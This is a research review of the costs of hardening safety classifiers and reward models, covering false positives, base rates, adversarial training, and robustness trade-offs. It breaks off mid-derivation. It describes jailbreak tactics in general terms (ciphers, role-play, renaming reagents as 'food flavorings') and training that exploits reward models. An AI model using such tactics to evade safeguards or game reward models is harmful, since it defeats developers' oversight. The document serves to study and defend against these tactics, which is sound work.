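# The costs of making classifiers and reward models robust

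## The costs and how they are measured

Safety classifiers and reward models are machine-learning models that judge other models' inputs or outputs. A safety classifier labels a prompt or an answer as harmful or harmless, and its developer blocks the harmful ones. A reward model scores answers, and developers train a second model to write answers that score higher. Developers use both in place of human judgement where it would be impractical for people to check every item.

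Classifiers and reward models make mistakes that an attacker or a training process can search for. Developers harden the models by training or configuring them to stay correct on inputs made to fool them. Hardening works to a degree, but it has drawbacks. Published measurements of these drawbacks range from a few hundredths of a percent of requests refused to nearly half, partly because the systems differ and partly because the researchers counted different things.

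### How classifiers and reward models fail

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the safeguards that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, built against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. One classifier checks the user's prompt. Another scores the answer token by token (each a word or a piece of one) and cuts the answer off once the score passes a set level. Allowed and forbidden content can look similar. Anthropic's announcement of the work, also titled *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), gives recipes for mustard as an example of allowed content and recipes for mustard gas as an example of forbidden content.

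People evade such filters with jailbreaks, prompts written to get a harmful request past the safeguards. They write the request in cipher, present it as role-play, or replace the name of a nerve agent with a harmless word. Developers worry most about a universal jailbreak, one prompting method that defeats the safeguards on most harmful requests in a field, because a person with no expertise could reuse it for many questions.

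A reward model can fail without any attacker. Its developers train it on a limited set of human preferences, then train a language model to score highly on it. Because this second step searches for high-scoring answers, it finds answers that the reward model overrates as well as good ones. For instance, reward models tend to overrate long or flattering answers, so training against them can make a language model long-winded and flattering.

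In *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) showed how large a reward model's errors can be. They trained a language model to get high scores from a reward model that ranked first on a public benchmark, but scrambled the language model's words into nonsense before scoring. After training, the nonsense scored 43.78 on average, compared with 17.48 for reference answers from GPT-5, and all 800 scrambled responses outscored their references. Random strings of tokens averaged −3.42, so strangeness alone does not explain the high scores. Training had found particular patterns that the reward model scores too highly. This is a worst case, because Zhang and colleagues switched off the penalty that usually keeps a model close to its starting point during training. Even so, the reward model's top rank on ordinary inputs did not indicate how it would score text optimized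 to exploit it.

The standard remedy is adversarial training, which Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) describe in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* as finding inputs that a model does especially badly on and then training the model on them. They built a filter to catch story continuations in which a character gets hurt, paid contractors to write injuries that the filter missed, and trained the filter on them. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) applies the idea to models that score answers. A separate model learns to write answers that the target reward model rates highly and a second reward model rates very low. These answers are probably bad, so they are used as training data.

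Developers can also harden a classifier by making it stricter or by giving it more context. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) took the second approach in *Constitutional Classifiers++* after attackers got Claude to refer to chemical reagents as "food flavorings". A classifier that was given only the answer had little chance of catching that. The replacement is given the prompt and the answer together, and cost about 50% more to run than the previous system.

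### Five costs and who bears them

The most visible cost is the false positive, a harmless item treated as harmful. False positives affect people whose legitimate questions are close to a forbidden topic. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in 2026, it deliberately blocked almost all biology queries and passed them to a less capable model, an arrangement called a fallback. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), this let the company offer the model early to users in other fields. Meanwhile, biologists and people who wanted help with a lab result mostly got answers from the less capable model.

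Discarded or degraded output is harder to notice than a refusal. A system that generates several drafts and filters them throws away some good ones without the reader seeing a refusal. At its strictest usable setting, the filter of Ziegler and colleagues rejected 50–60% of proposed continuations, so the operator had to generate roughly two to two and a half drafts for each one kept. The reader is worse off only if the surviving drafts are worse. A reward model makes the equivalent error when it scores a good answer too low. The model in training learns to avoid such answers, and every later user gets a slightly worse model, with no refusal message to reveal the problem.

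Lower clean performance means lower accuracy on inputs that nobody has tampered with. This loss affects all users, including those who never encounter an attack. Adversarial training does not always cause it, and Ziegler and colleagues found no such loss in their filter.

Inference overhead is the extra computation that a safeguard adds to each answer. The developer pays for the hardware and may pass the expense on to users, who may also wait longer for answers. Sharma and colleagues put the overhead at 23.7% of the cost of running the unguarded model. Google DeepMind's *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) reports a design in which a probe, a very small classifier that works from the internal activations of the model it guards, handles most of the traffic and passes the rest to a full language model. This cascade made fewer errors than the language model alone, at about a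 fiftieth of the cost. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the first is relative to the cost of producing an answer and the second to the cost of running another classifier.

Developers also pay for training and labelling, both before the system has any users and again whenever new attacks turn up. Ziegler and colleagues started from 166,210 labelled snippets. Contractors with a purpose-built tool took 13 minutes on average to find a mistake in the original filter and 26 minutes after adversarial training; without the tool, the time rose from 20 minutes to 44. The longer times are evidence that the training worked, but they also mean that finding each new example for the next round takes about twice as much contractor time as before.

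### Thresholds, recall and the ROC curve

Most classifiers produce a score, and the developer picks a threshold above which the system acts. Lowering the threshold catches more harm and flags more harmless items. Two rates describe the result:

recall = harmful items flagged / all harmful items

false-positive rate = harmless items flagged / all harmless items

Some researchers report the miss rate, the share of harmful items that get through, instead of recall. A recall of 95% is a miss rate of 5%. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (2026), a test of language models as monitors, uses this measure. Neither recall nor the false positive rate is very informative alone, because a filter can achieve perfect recall by flagging everything or avoid false positives by flagging nothing.

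The ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve plots recall on the vertical axis against the false-positive rate on the horizontal axis, with one point for each threshold. Random guessing produces a diagonal line. A good classifier's curve rises steeply near the left edge because the classifier can catch most harmful items while flagging few harmless ones.

A developer who wants to catch more harm can therefore move along the curve or move to a better one. Suppose, with invented figures, that a classifier catches 80% of harmful requests at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, and 95% at a rate of 1%. Lowering the threshold from the first setting to the second moves along the curve, which adds 15 points of recall but produces ten times as many false flags. If the developer instead trains a new classifier that catches 95% at a rate of 0.1%, the curve itself is better, and recall rises by the same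 amount without the extra false flags.

Sharma and colleagues chose a point on the curve between recall and false positives by trying many combinations of thresholds for the prompt and answer classifiers. They kept the combination with the highest recall on jailbreaks, subject to ceilings on false positives for several kinds of harmless traffic. In a separate experiment, they improved the curve itself by training classifiers of five sizes. At a fixed false-positive rate, recall rose with size, but larger classifiers cost more to train and run. Developers can often reduce false positives by using more computation, so a claim that one cost has fallen is a reason to check the other four.

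Telling whether a developer has improved a classifier's trade-off curve or only moved along it requires both the false-positive rate and recall, before and after the change. In August 2026 Anthropic updated the biology classifier on Fable 5 and reported about 85% fewer biology-related fallbacks. The company credits the classifier's improved ability to tell benign queries from dual-use ones, which would mean a better curve. But it had also rewritten the rules on what the classifier should block, with detailed exceptions for benign uses, and it gave no figures for recall, saying only that the new version would "generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use content. The improvement may well be real, but it is impossible to tell from the 85% figure how much of the drop came from better discrimination.

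Recall also depends on the attacks in the test. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026) reports that language models' own refusals caught 64.8% of harmful prompts when the attacker only reworded them and 4.7% when the attacker framed them persuasively. An attacker will choose persuasive framing, so researchers who study hardened classifiers often report how long skilled people needed to break them, alongside or instead of recall on a fixed list of attacks.

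The same distinction applies to reward models, although they have no single threshold. A developer can lower the score of every answer the reward model is uncertain about, which stops some exploits but also penalizes unusual good answers. Alternatively, the developer can train a reward model that distinguishes exploits from unusual good answers.

### A million exchanges

Small rates are deceptive when harm is rare. Take an invented service with 1,000,000 exchanges, each a prompt and its answer, of which 1 in 100,000 is harmful. That makes 10 harmful exchanges and 999,990 harmless ones. A classifier with 95% recall catches 9.5 of the 10 on average. At a false-positive rate of 0.05% it also flags about 500 harmless exchanges, and at 0.38% about 3,800. (Anthropic has reported both percentages for refusals in production, the higher one in 2025 and the lower in 2026.)

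| Harmful share of traffic | False-positive rate | True flags | False flags | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.05% | 9.5 | 500 | 1.9% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.38% | 9.5 | 3,800 | 0.25% |
| 8 in 100 | 0.05% | 76,000 | 460 | 99.4% |
| 8 in 100 | 0.38% | 76,000 | 3,496 | 95.6% |

Even at the lower rate, about 53 of every 54 flags are mistakes. For half of the flags to be right, the false-positive rate would have to fall another fiftyfold, to about 0.001%. Catching more of the harmful exchanges would barely help, because there are only 10 to find.

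The bottom half of the table uses the same classifiers but changes the base rate, the share of traffic that is harmful, to 8%. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), which tests whether monitors can predict misbehaviour before it happens, borrows this figure from malicious user queries as the closest available proxy. At that base rate, nearly every flag is right. People who hear "a false-positive rate of 0.05%" tend to picture the bottom half of the table even when the top half describes the true situation, a mistake psychologists call the base-rate fallacy.

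The problem arose in computer security long before it arose in chatbots. *Living-off-the-Land Abuse Detection Using Natural Language Processing and Supervised Learning* (2022), on detecting malicious commands, retells an example from the security researcher Axelsson, in which a disease affects 1 person in 10,000 and a test for it has a 1% false-positive rate. Somebody who tests positive has less than a 1% chance of being ill. The paper recommends tolerating false alarms and having analysts sift them, since a stricter standard would let real attacks through. That is sensible when an analyst can check a false alarm in a minute. But no analyst reviews the decisions of a chatbot filter that blocks in real time, so each false alarm affects a user. A cascade partly solves this, because a false alarm from the lightweight first stage only triggers more computation by the second. In the system of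 Cunningham and colleagues, the first stage passed on about 5.5% of traffic and the whole system flagged 0.05%.

Whether 500 false flags are too many depends on how much harm the nine or ten stopped requests would have led to, and for nerve agents that could be a great deal.

### Exchanges and sessions

A rate of 0.05% per exchange sounds negligible, but people use these systems in sessions. If errors were independent, the chance of at least one false flag in a session of 100 exchanges would be

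1 − (1 − 0.0005)^100 ≈ 4.9%

or about one session in twenty. Errors are not independent, however. One user's exchanges resemble each other, and a classifier that misreads a chemistry student's first question will probably misread her fifth. Sharma and colleagues noticed a larger increase in false positives on chemistry-related queries than on general traffic. Misses cluster too: *Clio* (2024), Anthropic's study of how people use Claude, found that its safety classifiers often failed to flag translations of sexually explicit material.

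Clustering changes how many users false flags affect, and how badly. If the invented million exchanges are divided into 10,000 sessions of 100 and the 500 false flags are scattered at random, about 488 sessions contain at least one, and most of those users rephrase and carry on. If the flags cluster completely, they fill 5 sessions, and 5 people cannot use the product at all. A false flag rate of 0.05% per exchange can therefore affect anywhere from 0.05% to 5% of sessions.

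Fable 5 is an example of uneven flagging. At launch, Anthropic said that the safeguards triggered in under 5% of sessions on average. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reported that independent testers saw a fallback rate of 100% on one benchmark, ProgramBench. Comparing "under 5% of sessions" with "0.05% of queries" also requires knowing how long the sessions are. If errors are independent, 5% of sessions means about 0.05% per exchange in sessions of 100 exchanges, and about 1% in sessions of 5.

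A developer who cares about whole sessions can use them to set the threshold. *E-valuator* (2025), a method for checking AI agents that work in many steps, takes runs that went well, records the highest alarm score in each run, and sets the threshold so that only a chosen share of these highest scores exceed it. The false-alarm rate then applies to the complete run, regardless of its length or how its errors cluster.

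### Which harmless traffic

The false-positive rate is an average over harmless items, so it depends on which items the researchers chose. Broadly, they have used three sources. Production traffic is what customers send. Public chat logs such as WildChat, which outsiders can also use, contain real conversations with other chatbots. Test sets such as XSTest and OR-Bench contain harmless prompts that look harmful.

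Borderline prompts give much higher rates, by design. *The Uncontrolled Variable* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) measured how often four commercial models refused harmless prompts without any separate classifier. The models refused 0–2% of neutral instructions and 11–16% of borderline prompts from OR-Bench. Attaching a blank white image raised one model's refusal rate on the borderline prompts from 12% to 63% but left its neutral rate at 2%. Filters show a similar pattern. *PGuard* (2026) tested versions of a guard model, a separate model that labels prompts and answers as safe or unsafe. These versions wrongly flagged about 6–15% of queries in the two test sets, 3.7–5.1% of real harmless text queries, and 0.1–0.6% of real harmless queries in multimodal traffic.

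Making harmless traffic deliberately difficult lowers some guards' scores far more than others'. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026) scores each guard by subtracting the percentage of harmless prompts it blocks from the percentage of harmful prompts it blocks. One guard's score fell from 87 points on ordinary harmless traffic to 22 on difficult traffic, while another's fell from 80 to 71. A test on ordinary traffic alone would therefore favor the first guard.

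Refusal rates differ even between two sets of ordinary conversations. Cunningham and colleagues calibrated the blocking classifiers in three of their systems to flag 0.1% of WildChat, and those systems refused between 0.036% and 0.073% of production traffic. This difference is small compared with the gap between WildChat and OR-Bench, but it is as large as some of the improvements that developers announce.

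A threshold tuned on one kind of harmless prompt can also do badly on another. In *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour*, a probe with a threshold set on alarming-sounding harmless prompts flagged 59% of harmless prompts written like jailbreaks, while the models' own refusals stopped 4% of them. Anyone who tested only the first set would have reported a better curve, even though the probe had mostly shifted its false alarms to other harmless prompts.

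Sample size also limits how precisely these costs can be measured. XSTest has 450 prompts, but *Safety for Whom?* (2026) explains that only the 250 safe ones count towards over-refusal (declining a request that the model should have answered). Each refusal therefore changes the measured rate by 0.4 percentage points, eight times the 0.05% that Anthropic reports for production. Large samples have the same problem when rates are low. Sharma and colleagues measured a 0.38-point increase in a sample of 5,000 conversations, which amounts to 19 conversations, and Anthropic says that the increase was not statistically significant.

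In production, developers can measure the flag rate but usually lack the labels needed to measure the false-positive rate. The flag rate is the share of all traffic that the classifier flags, rightly or wrongly. The 0.05% reported by Cunningham and colleagues is a flag rate. When harmful traffic is very rare, the two rates are nearly equal. In the first row of the table, the flag rate is 0.051% and the false-positive rate is 0.05%. If 8% of traffic were harmful, the flag rate would be 7.6% and the false-positive rate would still be 0.05%. A service under heavy attack will have a high flag rate because more of its traffic should be flagged, while a service that is rarely attacked may have a low flag rate even if every flag is a mistake.

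Labeled data would not fully settle how often a classifier makes mistakes, because developers disagree about what counts as a mistake, and the same developer sometimes uses different definitions. Anthropic deliberately blocks some probably harmless requests as a safety margin, so that fewer harmful ones get through. In its August 2026 post on biology, it counts blocked low-risk requests inside that margin as false positives. In its account of the successor model, Fable 5.1, it defines false positives as uses that the classifier "is not intended to block", which excludes requests blocked within the margin. Under the second definition, a company could widen its margin, block more harmless requests, and report no increase in false positives.

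## Image classifiers: accuracy lost to adversarial training

The drawbacks of hardening are easier to measure in image classifiers than in chatbot filters, because each test image has a label that nearly everyone accepts and researchers decide in advance how far an attacker may change it. Much of the work uses two collections of photographs. CIFAR-10 contains tiny pictures in ten categories, such as horse, ship and truck, and ImageNet contains larger pictures in a thousand categories. An attacker can make an ordinary classifier mistake a horse for a truck by changing every pixel slightly, usually too slightly for a person to notice.

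### Training against an attacker

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote adversarial training as one optimization problem inside another:

min over θ of the average over images of [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here x is an image, y its correct label, and θ the network's weights. The loss L grows as the network's answer gets worse. S is the set of changes δ the attacker may make. For CIFAR-10, it usually contains every change that moves no color value by more than 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. In the inner problem, the attacker looks for the change in S that raises the loss the most. In the outer problem, the developer looks for weights that keep the loss low even after that change. If the developer could bring this worst-case loss close to zero, no permitted change would fool the network.

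Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network, so Mądry and colleagues approximated it with projected gradient descent. This method starts from a random point within the permitted range around the image and calculates which direction to change each pixel to raise the loss. It moves every pixel a small step in that direction, pulls back any that have left the range, and repeats. For CIFAR-10 they used seven steps of size 2, then updated the weights as in ordinary training but on the altered image. Networks trained against a one-step attack at the full range of 8 overfitted to the few kinds of change it produces and had no resistance to the multi-step attack.

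Adversarial training takes much more compute than ordinary training because each attack step adds a forward and backward pass through the network. An ordinary update needs only one such pass, so an update with seven attack steps takes about eight times as much compute. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, put the figure at nine times for the ten-step attacks that are now common. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, put the usual slowdown at more than tenfold, though they pointed to newer algorithms that remove most of it.

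Adversarial training also requires larger networks. An ordinary classifier only has to separate images of different categories, but a robust one also has to keep the boundary between categories out of a small box around every image, which requires a more complicated boundary. When Mądry and colleagues trained small networks against the multi-step attack, the networks gave every image the same label, even though ordinary training could make them accurate. A larger network uses more computation for each image it classifies, so the extra computation continues after training ends.

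### Accuracy with and without hardening

Researchers measure a hardened classifier's clean accuracy, on unmodified test images, and its robust accuracy, on the same images after an attack. In the 2017 experiments, an ordinary network classified 95.2% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly. The hardened version classified 87.3% of clean images correctly, and 45.8% under a 20-step attack. By comparison, an undefended network tested by Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* scored 93.81% on clean images and 0.00% under attack.

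Adversarial training reduced accuracy much less on MNIST, an easier dataset of handwritten digits. Clean accuracy fell from 99.2% to 98.8%, and the network still classified 89.3% of images correctly under the most damaging attack that Mądry and colleagues tried.

These early figures are out of date. Researchers usually look for current ones on RobustBench, a public leaderboard that tests every entry with AutoAttack, a standard combination of four attacks. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) compared all 186 hardened models on RobustBench's four main lists with undefended models. The newest hardened model dates from 2024, so the best results listed in mid-2026 were already two years old.

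| Test set | Hardened model | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Mądry and colleagues, 2017 | 87.3% | 45.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | Zhang and colleagues, 2019 | 84.9% | 56.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | Bartoldson and colleagues, 2024 | 93.7% | 73.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | Top of RobustBench, 2024 entry | 93.6% | 75.3% |
| ImageNet | Top of RobustBench, 2024 entry | 78.8% | 62.1% |

The first two rows use 20-step attacks and the others use AutoAttack, which tends to give scores about a point lower. The ImageNet attacker may change each color value by at most 4 out of 255, half the CIFAR-10 limit.

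The clean accuracy lost to hardening today depends on the undefended network chosen for comparison. The leading CIFAR-10 entry is 5.9 points below the best undefended classifier, which reaches 99.5%. But undefended networks in the same family as that entry reach only about 95–96%, so the like-for-like loss is nearer two points. Bunzel found larger losses on average when comparing hardened models with undefended ones of the same or a related design: 7.6 points on CIFAR-10, 8.5 on ImageNet and 17.5 on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred categories. No hardened model beat its undefended counterpart by more than 0.4 points.

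Even the matched comparison probably slightly understates the accuracy lost to hardening. For ImageNet, Bunzel took the undefended models' scores from an older training recipe, although an improved one exists. About a quarter of the hardened CIFAR-10 models were trained on extra data.

As the accuracy loss fell from eight points to about two, adversarial training became worthwhile at much lower rates of attack. If all misclassifications are equally harmful and an undefended network gets every attacked image wrong, the 2017 figures imply that adversarial training reduces total errors only when attackers have altered more than about 15% of all images. With the 2024 figures, the threshold is 2–3%. Yang and colleagues worried that designers would forgo robustness for this reason, since a self-driving car passes far more ordinary street signs than altered ones.

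### An example in which the loss is unavoidable

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) describes a classification problem in which better engineering cannot remove the loss of accuracy. Each item has a label y, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability. One strong feature equals y with probability p and −y otherwise. Each item also has d weak features, each drawn from a normal distribution with mean ηy and variance 1, where η is small.

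A single weak feature predicts the label barely better than chance. But averaging d of them reduces the noise to a standard deviation of 1/√d, so if η is at least 3/√d, the average has the right sign more than 99% of the time. An ordinary classifier is therefore most accurate when it relies on the weak features.

Now let an attacker change every feature by up to 2η. With 10,000 weak features, η can be 0.03 and the permitted change 0.06, which is tiny next to the noise in each one. It is still enough to shift the mean of every weak feature from ηy to −ηy, so that together they look exactly as they would for the opposite label. The strong feature is +1 or −1 and barely moves. Tsipras and colleagues proved that for any classifier on this problem

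robust accuracy ≤ p / (1 − p) × clean error

If p = 0.95 and the clean error is 1%, the strong feature is misleading in 5% of clean items. Even if all of the classifier's errors fall among those items, it gets at least 80% of them right, which it can only do by following the weak features when the two kinds disagree. When the attacker flips the weak features of an item whose strong feature is correct, the result is indistinguishable from a clean item of the other label with a misleading strong feature. The classifier therefore assigns the other label at least 80% of the time and is right on at most 20% of these attacked items. They make up 95% of all items, so robust accuracy is at most 0.95 × 0.20 = 19%. The remaining 5% add nothing, because after the attack all their features point to the wrong label. If some of the clean errors fall elsewhere, robust accuracy is even lower.

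With a clean error of 4%, the limit on robust accuracy rises to 76%. A classifier that ignores the weak features scores 95% with or without an attack. Lowering clean accuracy from 99% to 95% can therefore raise robust accuracy from 19% to 95%, which many developers would accept, but no classifier can reach 99% on both. More data would not help, because the limit holds even for a classifier built with perfect knowledge of the distribution.

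*Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (2018) objects that the attack in this example does not produce proper adversarial examples. If the strong feature already points to the wrong label and the attacker changes the weak features to match, the altered item becomes more typical of that label than of its original one. Anyone who knew how the data were generated would also change their answer, so it seems odd to count the classifier's change as an error.

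### What the TRADES weight trades

Developers who accept some loss still have to decide how much. Zhang and colleagues offered a way to set it, using the identity

robust error = natural error + boundary error

Natural error is the share of clean images that the classifier gets wrong. Boundary error is the share that it gets right but that lie so close to its decision boundary that a permitted change would carry them across. Their training method, TRADES, has a term for each:

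loss = (loss on the clean image) + (1/λ) × (largest change in the prediction that an attacker can cause)

The first term rewards correct answers. The second pushes the boundary away from the images, and it makes no use of the correct label. The weight 1/λ sets the balance between them. In a test on CIFAR-10 with a fairly small network, raising it had these effects (the two error columns follow from the accuracies):

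| Weight 1/λ | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Natural error | Boundary error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.3% | 26.5% | 8.7% | 64.8% |
| 1 | 87.0% | 44.7% | 13.0% | 42.3% |
| 5 | 81.7% | 50.6% | 18.3% | 31.1% |

As the weight increases, each point of clean accuracy lost brings a smaller gain in robust accuracy. Raising the weight from 0.1 to 1 lowers clean accuracy by 4.3 points and raises robust accuracy by 18, whereas raising it from 1 to 5 lowers clean accuracy by another 5.3 points and raises robust accuracy by only 6. On MNIST, clean accuracy falls by a quarter of a point over the whole range of weights, presumably because digits are easier to tell apart.

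Changing this weight trades clean accuracy against robust accuracy, but better training can improve both. *Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory* (2025) replaced the TRADES loss with a different one and, without extra data, raised clean accuracy on CIFAR-100 by 2.54 points and robust accuracy by 1.12 points.

### Do real images force a trade-off?

Yang and colleagues replied to Tsipras and colleagues that classes of real images are well separated, unlike the two classes in the constructed example, which overlap because of noise. They measured the distance between images as the largest difference in any one color value, on a scale of 0 to 1. The closest two CIFAR-10 training images with different labels were 0.212 apart, while the attacker may change an image by only 0.031. Classes in MNIST, SVHN (a set of house numbers), and a reduced version of ImageNet were also separated by more than twice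 the attack radius, once the researchers set aside a handful of duplicates and very noisy images.

If classes are separated like this, a classifier that is both accurate and robust must exist. When any two images of different classes are at least 2r apart, one such classifier assigns each image to the class with the nearest member. A picture of a horse starts at distance 0 from the horses and at least 2r from every other class. If an attacker moves it by less than r, it is still less than r from the horses and more than r from the other classes, so the classifier still labels it a horse.

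Building this classifier would require every possible picture of a horse, but a developer has only a sample. Also, two different photographs will usually differ by more than 0.06 in at least one pixel whatever they show, so the separation is little evidence of how hard the categories are to learn. Tsipras and colleagues had anticipated part of the reply, writing that even if an accurate and robust classifier exists, current networks may owe some of their accuracy to fragile cues, which adversarial training removes.

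Yang and colleagues proved that the trade-off is avoidable in principle, and they attribute the lost accuracy to training methods, particularly to poor generalization. Their adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network scored 99.84% on clean training images but 83.51% on clean test images, and under attack the gap was 50 points. They then added dropout, a standard technique that randomly switches off parts of a network during training so that it memorizes less. On SVHN, this raised one TRADES network's clean accuracy from 91.85% to 94.10%, within three points of an ordinary network's, and its robust accuracy from 54.37% to 62.41%. On CIFAR-10, dropout raised robust accuracy by up to about four points, but the best robustly trained network was still more than seven points less accurate on clean images than an ordinary one.

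Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy*, gave a more specific account of how hardening can reduce accuracy even when a perfect classifier exists. Their simplest case is a linear model with three weights, where the true values of the first two are 1 and 0 and the only training example reveals only the third. Training picks the smallest weights that fit the data, so it leaves the first two at 0. If an extra example, also correct, reveals only the sum of the first two weights, the smallest weights that fit are 0.5 and 0.5. This moves the first weight closer to its true value and the second further away. Clean error rises if, across ordinary inputs, the variance of the second feature is more than three times that of the first. The extra example can do harm because there is too little data to determine all the weights,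 and enough examples would remove the problem.

If this account is right, the loss in accuracy should shrink as the training set grows, and Raghunathan and colleagues found that it did on CIFAR-10. Tsipras and colleagues had earlier reported nearly the opposite, most clearly on MNIST. In their experiments, adversarial training improved clean accuracy when there were few training examples and reduced it only as the training set grew. The improvement was smaller on CIFAR-10, so both findings may be right, but neither trend can safely be extrapolated to unlimited data.

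Raghunathan and colleagues studied robust self-training as a remedy. The developer trains an ordinary classifier on the labeled images, uses it to label many unlabeled ones, and then trains the hardened classifier on both sets. The added labels keep the hardened classifier's predictions on clean inputs close to the ordinary one's. The researchers proved that this eliminates the trade-off in linear regression without noise. On CIFAR-10, with unlabeled pictures from a larger collection, it improved both clean and robust accuracy over plain adversarial training at every training-set size they tried, and most when labeled images were scarce. The unlabeled data seem essential, because a large loss remained when Yang and colleagues tried a version that used only labeled images. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) also stresses the amount of training data, and concludes that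 the difficulty lies in learning robust classifiers that generalize well.

### How far scale can go

If data are the bottleneck, generated images are an obvious way to get more. Bartoldson and colleagues trained eight sizes of network, from 6 million to 316 million weights, on between 5 million and 100 million synthetic CIFAR-10 images. They used seven image generators of differing quality, and then fitted formulas that predict the loss under attack. One of them is

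L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

where N is the number of weights, D is the number of training images, and the other letters are constants estimated from the experiments. The first two terms shrink as the network and the data grow. E is the loss that would remain with an infinite amount of both. Better synthetic images lower B and E, so quality affects the ceiling as well as the speed of progress.

The formulas showed that earlier researchers had trained networks that were too large on too little data. With the same training compute as the previous record holder, Bartoldson and colleagues trained a network less than a third of the size. It reached 71.59% accuracy under attack, about a point higher than the record holder, and 93.11% on clean images. Their best network, trained on 500 million samples, reached 73.71% under attack and 93.68% on clean images. Developers can also choose a smaller network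 than the formulas recommend. Halving the recommended size is predicted to add only about 10% to the training compute, and the hardened model then takes less compute each time it runs.

Scale alone looks much less promising. Even with unlimited perfect training images, the formulas predict that robust accuracy levels off near 90%. Bartoldson and colleagues estimated that matching human performance would take about 10^30 arithmetic operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 high-end processors. Training their best network took a little over 10^21 operations.

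To measure human accuracy, three members of the team then labeled by eye the 2,629 of 10,000 test images that their best network had misclassified under attack. Assuming people would have classified all the other images correctly, their average accuracy would be 90.46%, close to the predicted ceiling. People fell short of 100% partly because the attack had sometimes changed what the picture showed. The researchers judged 727 images invalid, meaning the original object was no longer recognizable or the picture now seemed to show something else. Without these images, the network scored 79.49% and the people 96.46%.

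The 90% figure comes from only three colleagues, and the attack was aimed at the network, so it does not measure how well people would do against an attack designed for them. Still, if the finding holds up, it complicates both sides of the dispute about whether the trade-off is inherent. Raghunathan and colleagues had taken human vision as proof that a fully accurate and robust classifier exists, because they held that people cannot see the permitted changes, but at this attack size people sometimes can. Yang and colleagues had shown that the categories are far apart in pixel distance, but evidently a change much smaller than that distance can make an image look like it belongs to a different category. The objection that the attacker changes the true answer, which was raised against the example of Tsipras and colleagues, also applies to part of the CIFAR-10 benchmark.

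None of this explains the whole loss of clean accuracy, which has shrunk over time. On ImageNet, Bunzel found that the average clean accuracy of hardened models rose from 62.6% for those published in 2019 to 77.4% for those published in 2024. The best undefended model improved only from 87.5% to 91.0%, so the gap fell from 25 points to 14. The averages mix many designs, so they are a rough guide. *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* (2026) reports training one network against attacks of several sizes. Using a larger network raised clean CIFAR-10 accuracy from 92.08% to 94.19% and accuracy under the largest attack from 43.45% to 48.27%. Giving more weight to clean images then improved both measures for the smaller network, but for the larger one it raised clean accuracy by 0.4 points and lowered accuracy under the largest attack by 1.6. Larger networks and better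 data seem to reduce the loss substantially without removing it, but they require more compute.

### Text and reward models

All of these results depend on S, the set of permitted changes. S is convenient to define for images, where no pixel value may change by more than 8 out of 255. Text has no comparable limit, because a jailbreak can disguise a request so thoroughly that it shares no words with the original. A language model being trained against a reward model may write any answer. Tsipras and colleagues noted that the right choice of S depends on the domain, and Yang and colleagues cautioned that even for images, small pixel changes cover only a small part of the possible attacks.

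The min-max objective still describes what developers of text classifiers are trying to do, but the inner problem is harder because text consists of separate words, so an attacker can't nudge it in the direction that raises the loss. The contractors who searched for mistakes in Ziegler and colleagues' injury filter were solving the inner problem by hand. Scale may also help less reliably for text. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) notes that larger image models generally resist attacks better on ImageNet, while earlier work found no consistent improvement in larger language models.

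Labels also take more work to obtain for text than for images. A slightly altered picture of a horse is nearly always still a picture of a horse, so adversarial training on images can reuse the original label. But a reworded request may have become harmless, and an answer that a language model has optimized for a high score may really be better. Somebody has to judge each new example before a developer can train on it. Wrong judgements train the classifier to block harmless requests or the reward model to mark down good answers.

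The example of Tsipras and colleagues probably carries over best, because it applies to any cue, not just pixels, that is informative on ordinary inputs and easy for an attacker to change. The name of a chemical is such a cue for a safety classifier, and the length of an answer is one for a reward model. A model trained to ignore such cues loses whatever accuracy they provided on ordinary inputs, unless it can find better evidence elsewhere in the text. The injury filter apparently found such evidence, since Ziegler and colleagues measured no loss of performance on ordinary inputs.

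## Redwood Research's injury filter: strict thresholds and output quality

Ziegler and colleagues at Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, measured whether a hardened text classifier made the text readers received any worse. They wanted a task in which one kind of failure must never happen, as a stand-in for catastrophic behavior by future AI systems. They chose the task of continuing a story without hurting anyone in it because people without special training could judge the results.

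A language model with 2.7 billion parameters, which the team fine-tuned on fan fiction, reads three sentences of a story and writes a fourth. A classifier about a ninth of that size then estimates the probability that the new sentence describes an injury. Injuries count if they are at least as severe as a bruise or a cut. Illness and death also count, as does a revelation that an earlier injury was worse than it had seemed. If the score is above the threshold, the system discards the sentence and the language model writes another. After 100 rejections, the system stops and outputs nothing.

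### How resampling absorbs false positives

When a chatbot's filter wrongly blocks an answer, the user loses that answer. Under resampling, a false positive usually costs one more draft. Suppose a fraction q of drafts pass the filter. The system always has to write a first draft, and with probability 1 − q it is then back where it started, so the expected number of drafts E satisfies

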